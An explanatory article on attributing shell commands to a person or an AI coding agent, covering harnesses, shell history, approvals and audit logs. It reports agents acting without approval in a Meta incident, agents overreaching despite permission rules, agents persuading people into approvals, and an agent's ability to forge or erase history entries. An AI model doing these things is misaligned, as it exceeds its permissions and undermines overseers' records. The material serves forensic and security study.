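# Telling human shell commands from AI agent commands: what shell history and audit logs can and cannot show

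## How a person and an AI agent each run a command

An AI coding agent is software that uses a language model to work on a programming task in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Many of these actions are shell commands, the one-line instructions engineers use to build, test, copy and delete things on Unix and Linux machines. Agents usually run on an engineer's own computer, under the engineer's account. The same command can therefore come from a person's typing or a model's output, and someone investigating it later may have no easy way to tell which.

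Suppose an engineer, Dana, has the account "dana" on web-1, the server that hosts her company's website. Each version of the site sits there in its own release directory. One Tuesday she logs in to web-1 from her laptop and deletes an old release by typing:

```
rm -rf /srv/site/releases/2026-09-14
```

The program `rm` removes files, and the options after it make it delete the directory and everything inside without a confirmation prompt. On Wednesday a colleague restores the release. On Thursday a coding agent that Dana started on her laptop, under her own account, connects to web-1 and runs the same command. Both times, the same directory is deleted under the same account.

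Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, in which the software company's security team explains why it began logging its own developers' agents, gives three situations where it matters whether a person or an agent ran a command. During an incident, responders need to know whether a person typed the command or a model generated it, perhaps after a poisoned README file had steered the model. In threat hunting, the search for unreported trouble, an analyst might ask which machines ran an agent that read a private key file last week. For governance, the company wants an inventory of the outside tool servers its engineers' agents connect to, since each is a third party with access to a developer's conversation. Of the three, only incident response is likely to depend on a single command like the one on web-1. If Dana deleted the wrong directory by mistake, talking to her probably settles the matter,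 but if a planted instruction made her agent do it, responders also need to check every colleague's agent that read the same file.

### From the keyboard to a new process

A shell is a program that reads a command line and starts the programs named in it. Dana's account on web-1 uses bash, which the GNU free-software project maintains. GNU's *1.2 What is a shell?* explains that shells can run interactively, accepting input typed at a keyboard, or non-interactively, executing commands from a file or a string.

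A terminal sits between the keyboard and the shell. Terminals used to be physical machines, but nearly all are now pseudoterminals, which are pairs of linked virtual devices inside the operating system. A program holds one end, and the shell reads from the other, which behaves exactly like a classical terminal. According to the Linux man page *pty(7)*, whatever the program writes into its end arrives at the shell's end "as though it was input typed on a terminal". This includes special keys, so if the program writes the character for control-C, the system interrupts the running command as if someone had pressed the keys.

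Dana's Tuesday command passes through two pseudoterminals. The terminal window on her laptop is a program that holds one end of the first. The program at the other end is `ssh`, the client for Secure Shell (SSH), an encrypted connection for logging in to another machine. The client sends her keystrokes over the network to an SSH server program on web-1. When she logged in, that program checked her SSH key, opened a second pseudoterminal, and started bash on it under the account "dana". The server program writes each character it receives into one end of this pseudoterminal, and bash reads it from the other. So even when a person types every letter, the shell on web-1 gets its input from a program.

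When Dana presses Enter, bash finds that `rm` is a program on disk and starts it in two steps. Bash first calls `fork`, which makes the kernel, the core of the operating system, create a copy of bash. The copy then calls `execve` to replace its own program with `rm`. The result is a new process, or running program. Every process has a number and also carries the number of its parent, the process that created it. Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* specifies that the parent's number stays the same after `execve`, so the parent of `rm` is the bash that Dana was typing into. The chain of parents continues from that bash up to the SSH server program.

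A few commands run inside the shell without starting a new process. `cd`, for example, has to run there because it changes the shell's own current directory, which a separate process cannot do.

The new process inherits several things from its parent. It gets copies of the parent's user IDs, the numbers that identify an account, which the kernel checks before letting `rm` delete anything. It stays in the parent's session, a group of processes that share one controlling terminal. It also receives the environment, a list of name-and-value pairs such as `HOME=/home/dana`, which executed commands inherit from the shell, according to GNU. Anyone can add a pair before starting a program, and that program and its descendants will carry it unless a program along the way removes it.

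When `rm` starts, it has an account number, a parent process, a list of strings and perhaps a terminal, none of which refers to a human being. Inheritance also does not carry over from one machine to another. The SSH server program starts the shell on web-1, so the shell's parent is on web-1 and its environment comes from there too, apart from the few variables that SSH is configured to pass along.

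### From a model's output to the same process

A language model on its own can't delete a directory. It produces output, and some other program has to act on it. Anthropic's *bash tool*, the documentation for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, is blunt about this: "Claude doesn't run commands itself." The developer's application sends the model a request together with a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured block that names a tool and a command, the application runs the command, and the output goes back to the model in another block. On Thursday the block from Dana's agent might look like this:

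```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_example",
  "name": "bash",
  "input": {
    "command": "ssh web-1 'rm -rf /srv/site/releases/2026-09-14'"
  }
}
```

At this stage the command is data that has arrived on a laptop. OpenAI divides the work the same way. Its interface returns only instructions, and the customer's own runtime executes the commands, according to OpenAI's *Local shell*.

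The harness is the ordinary program that receives the block and acts on it. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses that a person can start from a command line. Microsoft also uses the term. Its *Choose an agent harness* lists Claude and Codex among the options for its VS Code editor.

The harness may ask the person for approval before it runs a command. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, the person can allow a call once or skip it, but Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* notes that permission levels and saved approvals affect whether a prompt appears. Anthropic lets Claude Code run a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, and in auto mode a classifier decides most permission prompts in the person's place. So Dana may have read and allowed the deletion command on Thursday, or it may have run without a prompt while she was away.

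If the call goes ahead, the harness starts a process in the same two steps that bash used on Tuesday. haolipeng's *Monitoring Commands Executed by Claude Code with eBPF* describes these steps for `git status`. Claude Code forks a child process, and the child becomes `/bin/sh -c "git status"`. Dana started the harness from her own shell, so the harness and everything it starts have her user ID. The SSH client it launches can use her key.

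Environment variables pass down the same way, although a harness can change them first. OpenAI's *Config basics* describes a setting that limits which variables Codex passes to the commands it starts. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes a settings file that can add variables to Claude Code's environment or replace those it inherited from the shell.

### A fresh shell for each command

Harnesses pass a command to a shell in one of two ways. The simpler is to start a new shell for that command and let it exit afterwards. The `-c` in haolipeng's chain does this by making the shell read its commands from a string and then exit.

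A bash started like this is non-interactive. GNU's *6.1 Invoking Bash* defines bash as interactive if it was started without `-c` or a script to run, and if its standard input and standard error (the channels for taking input and reporting problems) are both terminals. The option `-i` forces interactive mode regardless. An interactive bash turns on command history by default.

Claude Code's Bash tool runs each command in a separate process, so an environment variable the model sets in one command is gone by the next. A change of directory does carry over in the main session, but only because the harness tracks it, and only within the project directory or others the user has added. At the start of a session, the harness also loads the user's shell startup file, captures the aliases and functions defined there, and applies them to every command. If Dana has defined `gs` as short for `git status`,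 her agent can use `gs` too.

Some agents instead keep one shell running and send it every command. Sample code in Anthropic's *bash tool* starts bash once and sends commands through a pipe, a one-way channel between programs. After each command, it sends an instruction to print a unique line so that the application can detect where the output ends. Variables and the working directory persist between commands, much as they do for a person. By GNU's definition this shell is still non-interactive, because a pipe isn't a terminal.

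If the harness runs the command in the block above on Thursday, the laptop starts a fresh shell, the shell starts `ssh`, and `ssh` passes the deletion to web-1 as a string. The SSH server program on web-1 then starts Dana's bash with `-c` and, by default, opens no pseudoterminal. On Tuesday, she had an interactive shell and a terminal on the server. But engineers often type one-line `ssh` commands, and if Dana had typed this one on her laptop, web-1 would have started the same non-interactive shell. The difference comes from how SSH is used, and a person or an agent can use it either way.

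### Writing into a terminal

In the other method, the harness holds one end of a pseudoterminal and writes into it, as a terminal window does. This is useful because text editors, system monitors and programs that prompt for input partway through work badly or not at all without a terminal.

Gemini CLI has moved toward running commands in a pseudoterminal. According to an early edition of Google's *Shell Tool*, the harness ran each command as a subprocess with `bash -c`. After the change announced in Google's *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI*, it starts a new process inside a background pseudoterminal instead. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* describes a setting that controls this behavior and a fallback for machines that lack the necessary library. Codex has also moved toward pseudoterminals. An older edition of OpenAI's documentation listed its pseudoterminal-backed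 tool as experimental and off by default. By version 0.135, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135*, the tool was stable and on by default on macOS and Linux, but still off on Windows. Determining how an agent ran a past command therefore requires knowing the product's version and settings as well as its name.

A shell isn't interactive just because it runs in a terminal. If a harness starts `bash -c` inside a pseudoterminal, the programs that bash runs will find a terminal if they check for one, but bash itself is non-interactive because of the `-c`. To fully imitate a person typing commands, the harness has to start bash without a command, leave it waiting at its prompt, and then send it lines of input.

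VS Code has offered something close to this. Its Local harness runs the agent's commands in the editor's integrated terminal, which the developer can open, and tracks each command and its output with an add-on called shell integration. Microsoft has deprecated the Local harness and plans to remove it in February 2027. The Copilot harness that replaces it uses a separate built-in shell tool.

Thursday's agent could instead work through a terminal. The harness writes `ssh web-1` into an interactive shell on the laptop, waits for the server's prompt, then writes the `rm` line and the Enter character. The SSH server program on web-1 opens a pseudoterminal and starts an interactive bash under "dana". Bash reads the characters, forks, and starts `rm`. The account, the kind of parent process, the kind of terminal and the command are the same as on Tuesday, though the characters may arrive faster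 or all at once. The harness runs on the laptop, so it does not appear in the chain of processes on web-1.

It would appear there if Dana had logged in to web-1 and started the agent on the server. The line of parents would then run from `rm` up through a shell to the harness, then to the bash in which she launched it, and then to the SSH server program. Whether the server has a process that can be linked to an agent depends on where she started the agent.

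A person can also run a command through the agent's software. In a Copilot session in VS Code, Dana can type `!npm test` into the chat box, and the editor immediately runs `npm test` in the session's default shell. Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code* specifies that the editor does this without sending the message to the agent or asking for approval. The output appears in the chat transcript alongside the output of commands the model chose.

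## What "human origin" and "AI origin" mean

Some people at Dana's company will say her agent ran Thursday's `rm` command, because a model wrote it and a harness started it. Others will say Dana ran it, because she launched the agent, it used her account, and she may have clicked Allow. Both groups could agree on every fact about Thursday and still disagree, because "who ran it" can mean several things and they are answering different questions.

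Published research has the same ambiguity. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, define "agent attribution" as linking an agent's observed behavior to the account responsible for the model calls behind it. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) uses "agent attribution problem" to mean the problem of determining whether an agent's post on a website was its own or followed a person's private instructions. An investigator could identify the account and still not know whether anyone directed the post.

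### Five questions

The composer of a command is whoever chose its characters. A command keeps its composer when someone copies it, pastes it or reads it aloud. Some commands have two composers, as when a person edits a line that a model wrote.

The submitter of a command is whoever sends the finished text to be run. At a shell prompt, this means pressing Enter. An agent submits a command when the model puts it in a tool call and the harness hands it to a shell. Programs that only relay the text, such as the SSH client, aren't submitters.

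The approver of a command is whoever had a chance to stop it after another party submitted it, but let it run. Dana doesn't approve a command by typing it and pressing Enter, because that makes her its submitter. The approver can also be a classifier, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

A command uses the authority of the account or credential whose permissions the computer checks before it lets the command do anything. Both deletions on web-1 used the authority of the account "dana".

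A person or organization answers for a command if others can hold them responsible for its consequences. That depends on workplace rules, contracts and the law, so nothing on web-1 can show who is responsible.

A command run from Dana's account usually runs under her authority, and she is usually responsible for it, since the company gave her the account for her own use. If she puts `sudo` in front of a command, it normally runs with the permissions of root, the administrator account, but she is still responsible for it. The account name can't establish who composed, submitted or approved a command. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between authority and submission, recommending logs that record both who authorized an action and which agent performed it.

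Finding the submitter doesn't always lead to the person responsible, either. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility as a chain that can run from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service. In the paper's example, agent A hands a task to agent B, which calls a service that returns sensitive data. The log records agent B's call but not that agent A started the task, so a reader can identify the submitter but can't trace the request to a person.

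### Commands that a person and a model share

Tuesday's deletion is easy to classify because Dana both composed and submitted it. But ordinary work with AI tools produces many commands that a person and a model both contributed to.

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot how to delete an old release, pastes the `rm` command from the reply into her shell and presses Enter. The model composed the command and Dana submitted it. The process on web-1 is the same as if she had typed the command herself.

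Some terminals offer AI completions. Dana types `rm -rf /srv`, a model proposes the rest of the line, and she presses Tab to accept it and Enter to run it. She and the model wrote the line together, and the finished text doesn't show where her part ended. Ordinary tab completion differs because the shell fills in a name from the files on disk, without a model.

In dictation, the reverse of the chatbot case, the human composes the command and the agent submits it. For example, Dana tells her agent to run exactly `rm -rf /srv/site/releases/2026-09-14` on web-1, and it does. She counts as the composer only if the model reproduces her text. If she describes the result she wants, the model composes the command and may get it wrong. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one report, an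 attempt to delete a file named `~` erased the user's home directory, because a shell expands an unescaped `~` to the home directory's path.

A command alone doesn't show whether a person dictated it or the model came up with it. *Behind the Prompt* conjectures that for any post an agent writes on its own, some private instruction would have produced the same text. The paper makes an exception when an agent responds to an event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, because then nobody wrote the instruction after the event. The same reasoning applies to commands, though the harness on Dana's laptop may have saved the conversation, which would include her exact words.

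When Dana types `!npm test` into the chat box in VS Code, she both composes and submits the command, since it bypasses the model. Labeling tools can follow the same rule. For example, the shell-history program Atuin leaves commands that a person types this way in the opencode agent out of the agent's history, according to its *AI Agent Hooks* documentation.

These definitions are hardest to apply when a script runs long after it was written. Suppose a model writes a cleanup script, and Dana sets the server's scheduler to run it in a month. The scheduler then submits the script with no person or agent present. If the script finds and deletes the oldest release, the model composed the instruction to delete, but it didn't choose that particular release, because the directory name depends on what is on the disk when the script runs.

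### What an approval covers

When Dana approves an agent's command at a prompt, the model composed the command and the agent submitted it. How much an investigator can infer from her approval depends on what she could see. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program. If the project contains a malicious dependency, the build can read the user's SSH key and change their shell configuration, but the person approving it sees only an ordinary build command.

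People also click Allow for reasons that have little to do with the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. In one condition of an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent, including rules to ask them before certain actions. The agent still carried out 148 actions that the study counted as overreach. Participants had approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically. These figures leave out the actions that participants refused, so they don't show how often people approve requests. But a record with the entry "approved by the user" would have been accurate for about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that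 ran.

Blanket approval is weaker still. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems, most of which ask about single commands or calls. Copilot CLI and Codex also let a person grant broader permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. If Dana allowed all `ssh` commands on Thursday morning, her approval covered that afternoon's deletion only because it was an `ssh` command, and she may never have seen it.

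An approver can be held responsible for a decision they had little means to make. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) calls this "liability sinking". In its example, an operator under time pressure gets an approve button and a generated summary but cannot see the evidence or the alternatives. The operator's name goes on the approval, although the system has in effect made the choice.

The table gives the answers for all seven cases, assuming that Dana uses her own account and her employer holds account owners responsible for what their agents do.

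| Case | Composed | Submitted | Approved | Authority | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command copied from a chatbot | Model | Dana | No separate step | Dana's account | Dana |
| Completion accepted with Tab | Dana and model | Dana | No separate step | Dana's account | Dana |
| Agent command approved at a prompt | Model | Agent | Dana, for this command | Dana's account | Dana |
| Agent command under blanket approval | Model | Agent | Dana, in advance, for a class of commands | Dana's account | Dana |
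| Exact command dictated to an agent | Dana | Agent | Dana, at a prompt or in advance, if the harness requires it | Dana's account | Dana |
| Command typed in the agent's interface | Dana | Dana | No separate step | Dana's account | Dana |
| AI-written script run by a scheduler | Model, with details filled in at run time | Scheduler | Dana, in advance, if she reviewed the script | Account set in the schedule, here Dana's | Dana, who scheduled it |

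### Is a two-way label enough?

The authority column is essentially the same in all seven rows, but the composer and submitter columns often differ. A tool that labels each command "human" or "AI" has to use one column, whether or not its makers say which. If it uses composer, the chatbot command is AI and the dictated command is human. If it uses submitter, both labels are reversed. Some commands fit neither label: the line Dana and a model wrote together when the tool uses composer, and the scheduled script when it uses submitter. If an analyst merged the output of two tools that use different columns, "AI" would sometimes mean composed by AI and sometimes submitted by AI.

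The label also doesn't show whether anyone approved the command. Suppose the company requires a person to approve every deletion that an agent performs on web-1. An auditor can tell from the label "AI" that the rule applied, but not whether anyone followed it. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field the record lacks, no number of recorded events is enough to determine whether the system complied.

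Arguably, most investigations need only one of the five answers, so a single label is enough if it gives that one. Some organizations work this way. *PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web gateway through which scientists and their coding agents run jobs on shared computing clusters. A facility that runs such clusters needs to attribute every agent action to a user and keep it within that user's privileges, so each job carries the user's own identity, whether the person or an agent submitted it. That identity is enough to decide whose access to suspend if a job causes trouble.

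Responders at Dana's company who suspect a poisoned README file might need to know only whether a model composed the command. They would rule out a command that Dana dictated word for word, even though the agent submitted it, but would keep investigating one that she pasted from the agent's reply.

The reply seems right about individual investigations. It works less well as advice on what to record, because nobody knows in advance which question will come up. An investigator who has separate entries for composer, submitter and approver can always reduce them to one label, but can't recover them if only the label was recorded.

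### When the AI persuades and a person acts

Every answer can be "Dana" even if the idea came from an AI. Suppose her AI assistant tells her that nobody uses the September release any more and that she should free up the space. She types the `rm` command from memory and runs it. A log that names Dana as the person who ran the command is correct, but it contains nothing about the assistant.

In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, security executive Lenny Zeltser writes that older kinds of manipulation leave evidence, such as a phishing email in an inbox or a fraudulent call in phone logs. But when an employee carries out an action that an AI recommended, the audit log records a legitimate human action. Companies rarely link the AI conversation to what the employee then did, if they keep the conversation at all. Zeltser wants investigators to see what the agent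 suggested, because otherwise they will attribute AI-driven decisions to employees.

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes the problem in its top 10 for agentic applications as Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* describes the agent in this entry as an untraceable bad influence that manipulates a person into "performing the final, audited action". Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* applies the entry to approval prompts, where an agent gives a convincing reason and most people click yes. So an AI can influence the approver as well as the submitter.

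Bad advice can do the same damage without any manipulation. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes an engineer who asked an internal agent to analyze a technical question from a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval. An employee followed the inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours Meta staff had access to company and user data they weren't authorized to see. The Information, which first reported the incident, blamed an agent that acted without approval, but Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question".

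The two accounts are compatible if the forum post and the technical change are considered separately. The agent submitted the post without a person's approval. A human employee then acted on the advice and exposed the data. The Verge doesn't report whether the employee copied a command from the post, so it's unknown who or what composed the change. If the system logged the change under the employee's account, the log correctly identified the person who made it.

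Influence could be a sixth question, but it has no natural stopping point, because Dana could have got the idea from a chatbot, a colleague, a manual or all of them over several weeks. Composition is narrower because it concerns the characters of one command, which an investigator can compare with a chat transcript. To establish influence, the investigator needs both the transcript and a reason to think Dana would have acted differently without the advice.

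### A test for records of origin

Shell histories, audit logs and process records hold very different fields, so comparing them requires a common test. Forensic scientists use one called the likelihood ratio. Let *A* be the hypothesis that an agent submitted a command, *H* the hypothesis that a person did, and *E* an entry in some record. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding *E* if *A* is true, divided by the probability of finding *E* if *H* is true. A record distinguishes between the two origins only if this ratio differs from 1.

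The reason is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) writes it in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other. With *A* and *H* it becomes:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid H)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(H)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the odds before anyone reads the entry. Multiplying it by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards, on the left. If the ratio is 1, reading the entry doesn't change the probability. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) starts from the same idea, that evidence has value only insofar as it changes the probability of guilt.

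As an example with invented numbers, suppose agents submit 1 in 5 of the deletions that run on web-1 under Dana's account. Before anyone checks a log, the odds that an agent submitted a particular deletion are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The log then shows that the command ran in a non-interactive shell. Suppose this is true of 90% of the agents' deletions and 30% of Dana's own, because she sometimes types one-line `ssh` commands. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability to about 43%. The log also gives the account name, "dana", but that name appears whoever submitted the command, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%.

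A ratio applies to one question at a time. An interactive shell may be good evidence that Dana submitted a command but poor evidence that she composed it, because people paste commands from chatbots into interactive shells.

European forensic guidelines, quoted in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024), base the evaluation of evidence in every forensic discipline on likelihood ratios. They rule out an evaluation if the practitioner doesn't know enough to assign a ratio. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) objects that the ratio is a personal judgment, so Bayesian theory doesn't justify an expert supplying one for someone else to use in the formula. In the example, a colleague who thinks Dana uses one-line `ssh` commands for 60% of her deletions would get a ratio of 1.5 from the same log entry.

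## What shell history records and leaves out

Many people investigating Thursday's deletion would start with the shell history on web-1, the list of past command lines that bash shows when someone runs `history` or presses the up arrow. Programs, as well as people, can enter command lines, so the definition in GNU's *Bash History Facilities*, "the list of commands previously typed", is too narrow. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Bash manual* (2025) still has that wording.

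### From memory to the history file

By default, bash keeps a command history only when it runs interactively, according to GNU's *Interactive Shell Behavior*. Many agent harnesses start non-interactive shells, which keep no history unless a command turns it on.

When an interactive bash shell starts, it reads the history file into a list in memory. Bash adds each line Dana enters to that list and copies the latest entries into the file only when the shell exits. If she leaves a session open overnight, the file doesn't yet contain any commands from that session.

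Users can make bash save history sooner with `history -a`, which immediately appends new lines to the history file. Wooledge wiki's *How can I avoid losing any history lines?* describes running it automatically before each prompt. A line can still be lost if the shell terminates while that line's command is running, because bash never reaches the next prompt.

Four variables control most of what ends up in the file:

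| Variable | What it controls | If nobody sets it |
|---|---|---|
| `HISTFILE` | Which file bash reads and writes | `~/.bash_history` |
| `HISTSIZE` | How many entries bash keeps in memory and saves on exit | 500 |
| `HISTCONTROL` | Whether bash skips lines that start with a space or repeat the line before | Bash keeps both kinds |
| `HISTTIMEFORMAT` | Whether bash saves the time of each entry, and how it displays it | Bash saves no times |

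The last column shows GNU's defaults for bash, some of which Linux distributions change. When a user reported to a bash mailing list that commands starting with a space weren't being saved, Proulx (2015), in *Command line prefixed with space is not saved*, replied that bash leaves `HISTCONTROL` unset, but Ubuntu sets it in the startup file it gives each user. The *HISTCONTROL* entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques lists the value on some Linux systems as `ignoreboth`, which skips repeats and lines that start with a space. Few users of these systems chose the setting, and many probably don't know about it.

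### What a saved entry contains

Suppose web-1 runs Ubuntu, an administrator has set `HISTTIMEFORMAT`, and both of the week's deletions went through an interactive shell. The end of Dana's history file could look like this:

```
#1790690531
rm -rf /srv/site/releases/2026-09-14
#1790690540
exit
#1790869205
rm -rf /srv/site/releases/2026-09-14
```

The numbers count seconds since the start of 1970. The first stands for 14:02:11 UTC on Tuesday, 29 September 2026, and the last for 15:40:05 on Thursday. According to the GNU manual, bash writes times to the file only if `HISTTIMEFORMAT` is set, so on most machines the lines that start with `#` would be missing. datawookie's *Configuring Bash History on Linux* (2023) shows a file in the same format but claims, contrary to the manual, that bash always records a timestamp.

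Even the text of an entry can differ from what someone typed. Bash replaces history shortcuts before it saves a line, so if Dana types `sudo !!`, where `!!` stands for the previous command, the entry contains that command in full. But Bash saves the line before it fills in variables. If she types `rm -rf "$OLD"`, the entry contains `$OLD`, and a reader has to identify the directory some other way.

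A shell history entry contains only the command text and sometimes a timestamp. It doesn't include the working directory, the process ID, or whether the command succeeded, and it has no author field. A few add-on history tools, including Atuin, do have an author column.

The other common shell, zsh, works in much the same way but has its own settings, and it usually saves history to `~/.zsh_history`. Instead of `HISTCONTROL`, it has an option to skip lines that start with a space. Waylon Walker's *setopt HIST_IGNORE_SPACE* (2026) shows how to turn it on. Another option adds each command's start time and duration. Neither shell's history file identifies who or what entered a line.

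### The same deletion in four cases

The table compares four ways the deletion could reach web-1, assuming that Dana also uses bash on her laptop, web-1 has Ubuntu's `HISTCONTROL` setting, and every shell has since exited normally.

| How the deletion reaches web-1 | History on web-1 | History on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Dana logs in and types it | `rm` line | `ssh web-1` |
| The agent writes it into her interactive terminal | `rm` line | `ssh web-1` |
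| The agent runs it through a non-interactive shell | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dana logs in and types it with a leading space | Nothing | `ssh web-1` |

In the first two cases, bash on web-1 receives the same characters and saves the same line. If the server saves timestamps, they will differ, but a timestamp doesn't identify who sent the command.

The agent leaves no shell history in the third case because the shells on the laptop and on web-1 are both non-interactive. In the fourth case, Dana's bash is interactive and keeps a history, but `HISTCONTROL` makes it drop the line because the line starts with a space. The space doesn't necessarily mean she was hiding the command, since text copied from a web page or a chat window sometimes includes one.

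A line in the shell history on web-1 is therefore consistent with either Dana or her agent running the command, and so is a missing line. If an investigator knew how Dana works and how her agent is set up, either finding could still favor one of them somewhat by the likelihood-ratio test, but neither would be conclusive.

The laptop's history seems to separate the last two cases only weakly. Dana probably logs in to web-1 most days, so her laptop's history would contain `ssh web-1` whatever the agent did. The laptop's history is more useful if she types the whole deletion as one `ssh` command there. Web-1 then saves no history because its shell is non-interactive, but the laptop saves the full line. Responders who collect only the server's history would miss the command.

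Ubuntu's setting can also record two deletions as one. Suppose Dana had logged out on Tuesday by pressing control-D instead of typing `exit`. The `rm` line would have been the last entry in the file, and Bash would have skipped an identical line at the start of Thursday's session as a repeat. The file would show a single deletion, dated Tuesday, although the one that matters happened on Thursday. The Wooledge wiki warns more generally that removing duplicates hides how often someone ran a command and exactly when.

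### Do agent commands always appear in history?

Some developers think that whatever an agent runs ends up in their shell history, and with some products it has. In *Agent mode should never change user's bash history*, a bug report about a June 2025 build of the code editor Cursor, a user complains that the agent's commands went into their bash history. The user describes a possible accident in which the agent runs `rm -rf *` in a temporary directory and, moments later, the user presses the up arrow and Enter to repeat their own last command, but runs the agent's instead and loses their source code. In bash's default setup, each shell keeps its own history list in memory, so this could happen only if the user and the agent shared a shell, or if the user's shell started after the agent's had exited.

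An accident like this would also make the history harder to interpret. The agent composed `rm -rf *` and a person resubmitted it by pressing two keys, but both entries would have the same text.

But the claim is wrong as a general rule. Commands that a harness runs through `bash -c` normally leave no line in the history, as in the third case above. Even an agent that works in an interactive terminal may leave none. Visual Studio Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026), the release notes for an update of 8 January 2026, announced that commands run by the agent's terminal tool would no longer go into the history of bash, zsh, PowerShell or fish. In bash, the editor does this by setting `HISTCONTROL` to `ignorespace` and putting a space in front of the command, as in Dana's fourth case. Users can keep the agent's commands in their history by changing the `chat.tools.terminal.preventShellHistory`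 setting.

The method depends on the editor's shell integration and applies to the shell that the editor started. If an agent in VS Code opens an SSH session to web-1 and enters the deletion at the server's prompt, the laptop's `HISTCONTROL` doesn't apply there, and web-1 may save the line as usual. The setting may not matter for much longer, because Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness, which runs agent commands in the integrated terminal. To conclude anything from a missing line, an investigator has to know which version of the editor Dana had that day and how she had configured it.

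Keeping agent commands out of the user's history solves the problem with the up arrow, but it also loses the record of what the agent ran. A reply to the Cursor bug report suggests the better option of saving the agent's commands to a separate history file. That would keep the user's history clean and still let people look up the agent's commands.

### Wording and times as hints

Shell history can give people who know a user reason to suspect an agent, even if it can't identify one. Dana's colleagues know how she works, so if her history contained a 300-character line with four pipes and careful quoting, saved at 3:12 a.m., they would suspect the agent, and they would often be right.

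Harnesses can also leave their own code in shell history. *Cursor CLI fills zsh history file with shell env config snippets*, a bug report about a February 2026 version of Cursor's command-line agent, describes the program's set-up code appearing in a user's zsh history. People rarely type such lines by hand, so they are good evidence that the agent was active under that account. They are much weaker evidence that the agent ran a plain `rm` command a few lines further down. The user in that report also removed the set-up lines with a one-line filter, which erased this evidence from the history.

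These clues can have a likelihood ratio well above 1, but they are clues about behavior. To use them, a reader has to compare the line with what Dana usually types and what her agent usually writes, which an author field would make unnecessary, and the answer changes if either one's habits change. The comparison wouldn't help much with Thursday's deletion, since `rm -rf` followed by a full path is about the plainest way to delete a directory, and either Dana or a model could easily have written it.

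### Older weaknesses of history files

Forensic investigators distrusted shell history long before coding agents existed. *Linux Shell Forensic* (Mertens, 2026), a SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry published in August, lists the usual complaints. The shell updates the history file only when it exits, the order of commands is unreliable, timestamps are off by default, the file can have a size limit, and the user can edit or delete it.

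Fixing these weaknesses would not show who issued a command. Even if web-1 saved every line immediately, in order, with a time, in a file that nobody could change, Dana's line and the agent's would still have the same text and no recorded author. The weaknesses matter because they make it harder to combine the history with evidence of origin, such as the agent's own transcript.

Missing timestamps do the most harm here. If the transcript on Dana's laptop shows that the agent sent the deletion at 15:40:05 on Thursday, and the history on web-1 has an `rm` line from the same second, responders can match the two. Without timestamps, they have two identical lines and no good way to tell which one matches the transcript.

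The order of lines becomes even less reliable when a person and an agent work side by side. Each shell saves its lines when it exits, so a terminal that Dana opened in the morning and closed in the evening can put its lines after those of an agent session that ran at noon. The file doesn't mark where one shell's lines end and another's begin, so a reader may not be able to tell which commands came from the same session. Lines can also be lost. According to GNU, bash overwrites the history file on exit unless the `histappend` option is on, so a shell that closes late can erase what another shell saved in the meantime.

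Late writing and size limits matter mostly when a command is missing from the history file. If responders copy the disk while the agent's terminal is still open, the file won't contain the commands from that session. And with the default limit of 500 entries, an agent that runs a few hundred commands in an interactive shell can push out Dana's older ones. Mertens warns that a command's absence from Atuin's database is no evidence that nobody ran it, because users can exclude commands by pattern and commands from non-interactive shells never reach the database. The same is true of bash's history file, for the same reasons.

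Agents have made the ability to edit the history file a bigger problem. Dana could already edit it to hide her own commands, but an agent running under her account can edit it too, because it has the same user ID and the file's permissions can't keep it out. GNU's *Bash History Builtins* documents the commands either of them could use: `history -d` deletes an entry from the list in memory, `history -c` clears the list, and `history -w` overwrites the file with what is left. `history -s` adds any text to the list as an entry without running it. It first removes the last command from the list, which is normally the `history -s` line itself. In an interactive shell, either Dana or her agent could use it to leave an `rm` line in the file for a deletion that never happened.

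## Why audit logs name the account and not the actor

An audit log is harder to tamper with than a history file. On Linux, the kernel generates a record when a program makes a system call, and a background program, auditd, writes the record to a file that normally only root can change, so neither Dana nor her agent can edit it without becoming root. Using a non-interactive shell or starting a line with a space doesn't keep a command out of the log, because the kernel records the program starting rather than the line in the shell.

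Elastic describes auditd as providing a trail of "who did what and when". For Thursday's deletion, auditd would give a very good record of what was done and when, but it would identify who did it only by an account number.

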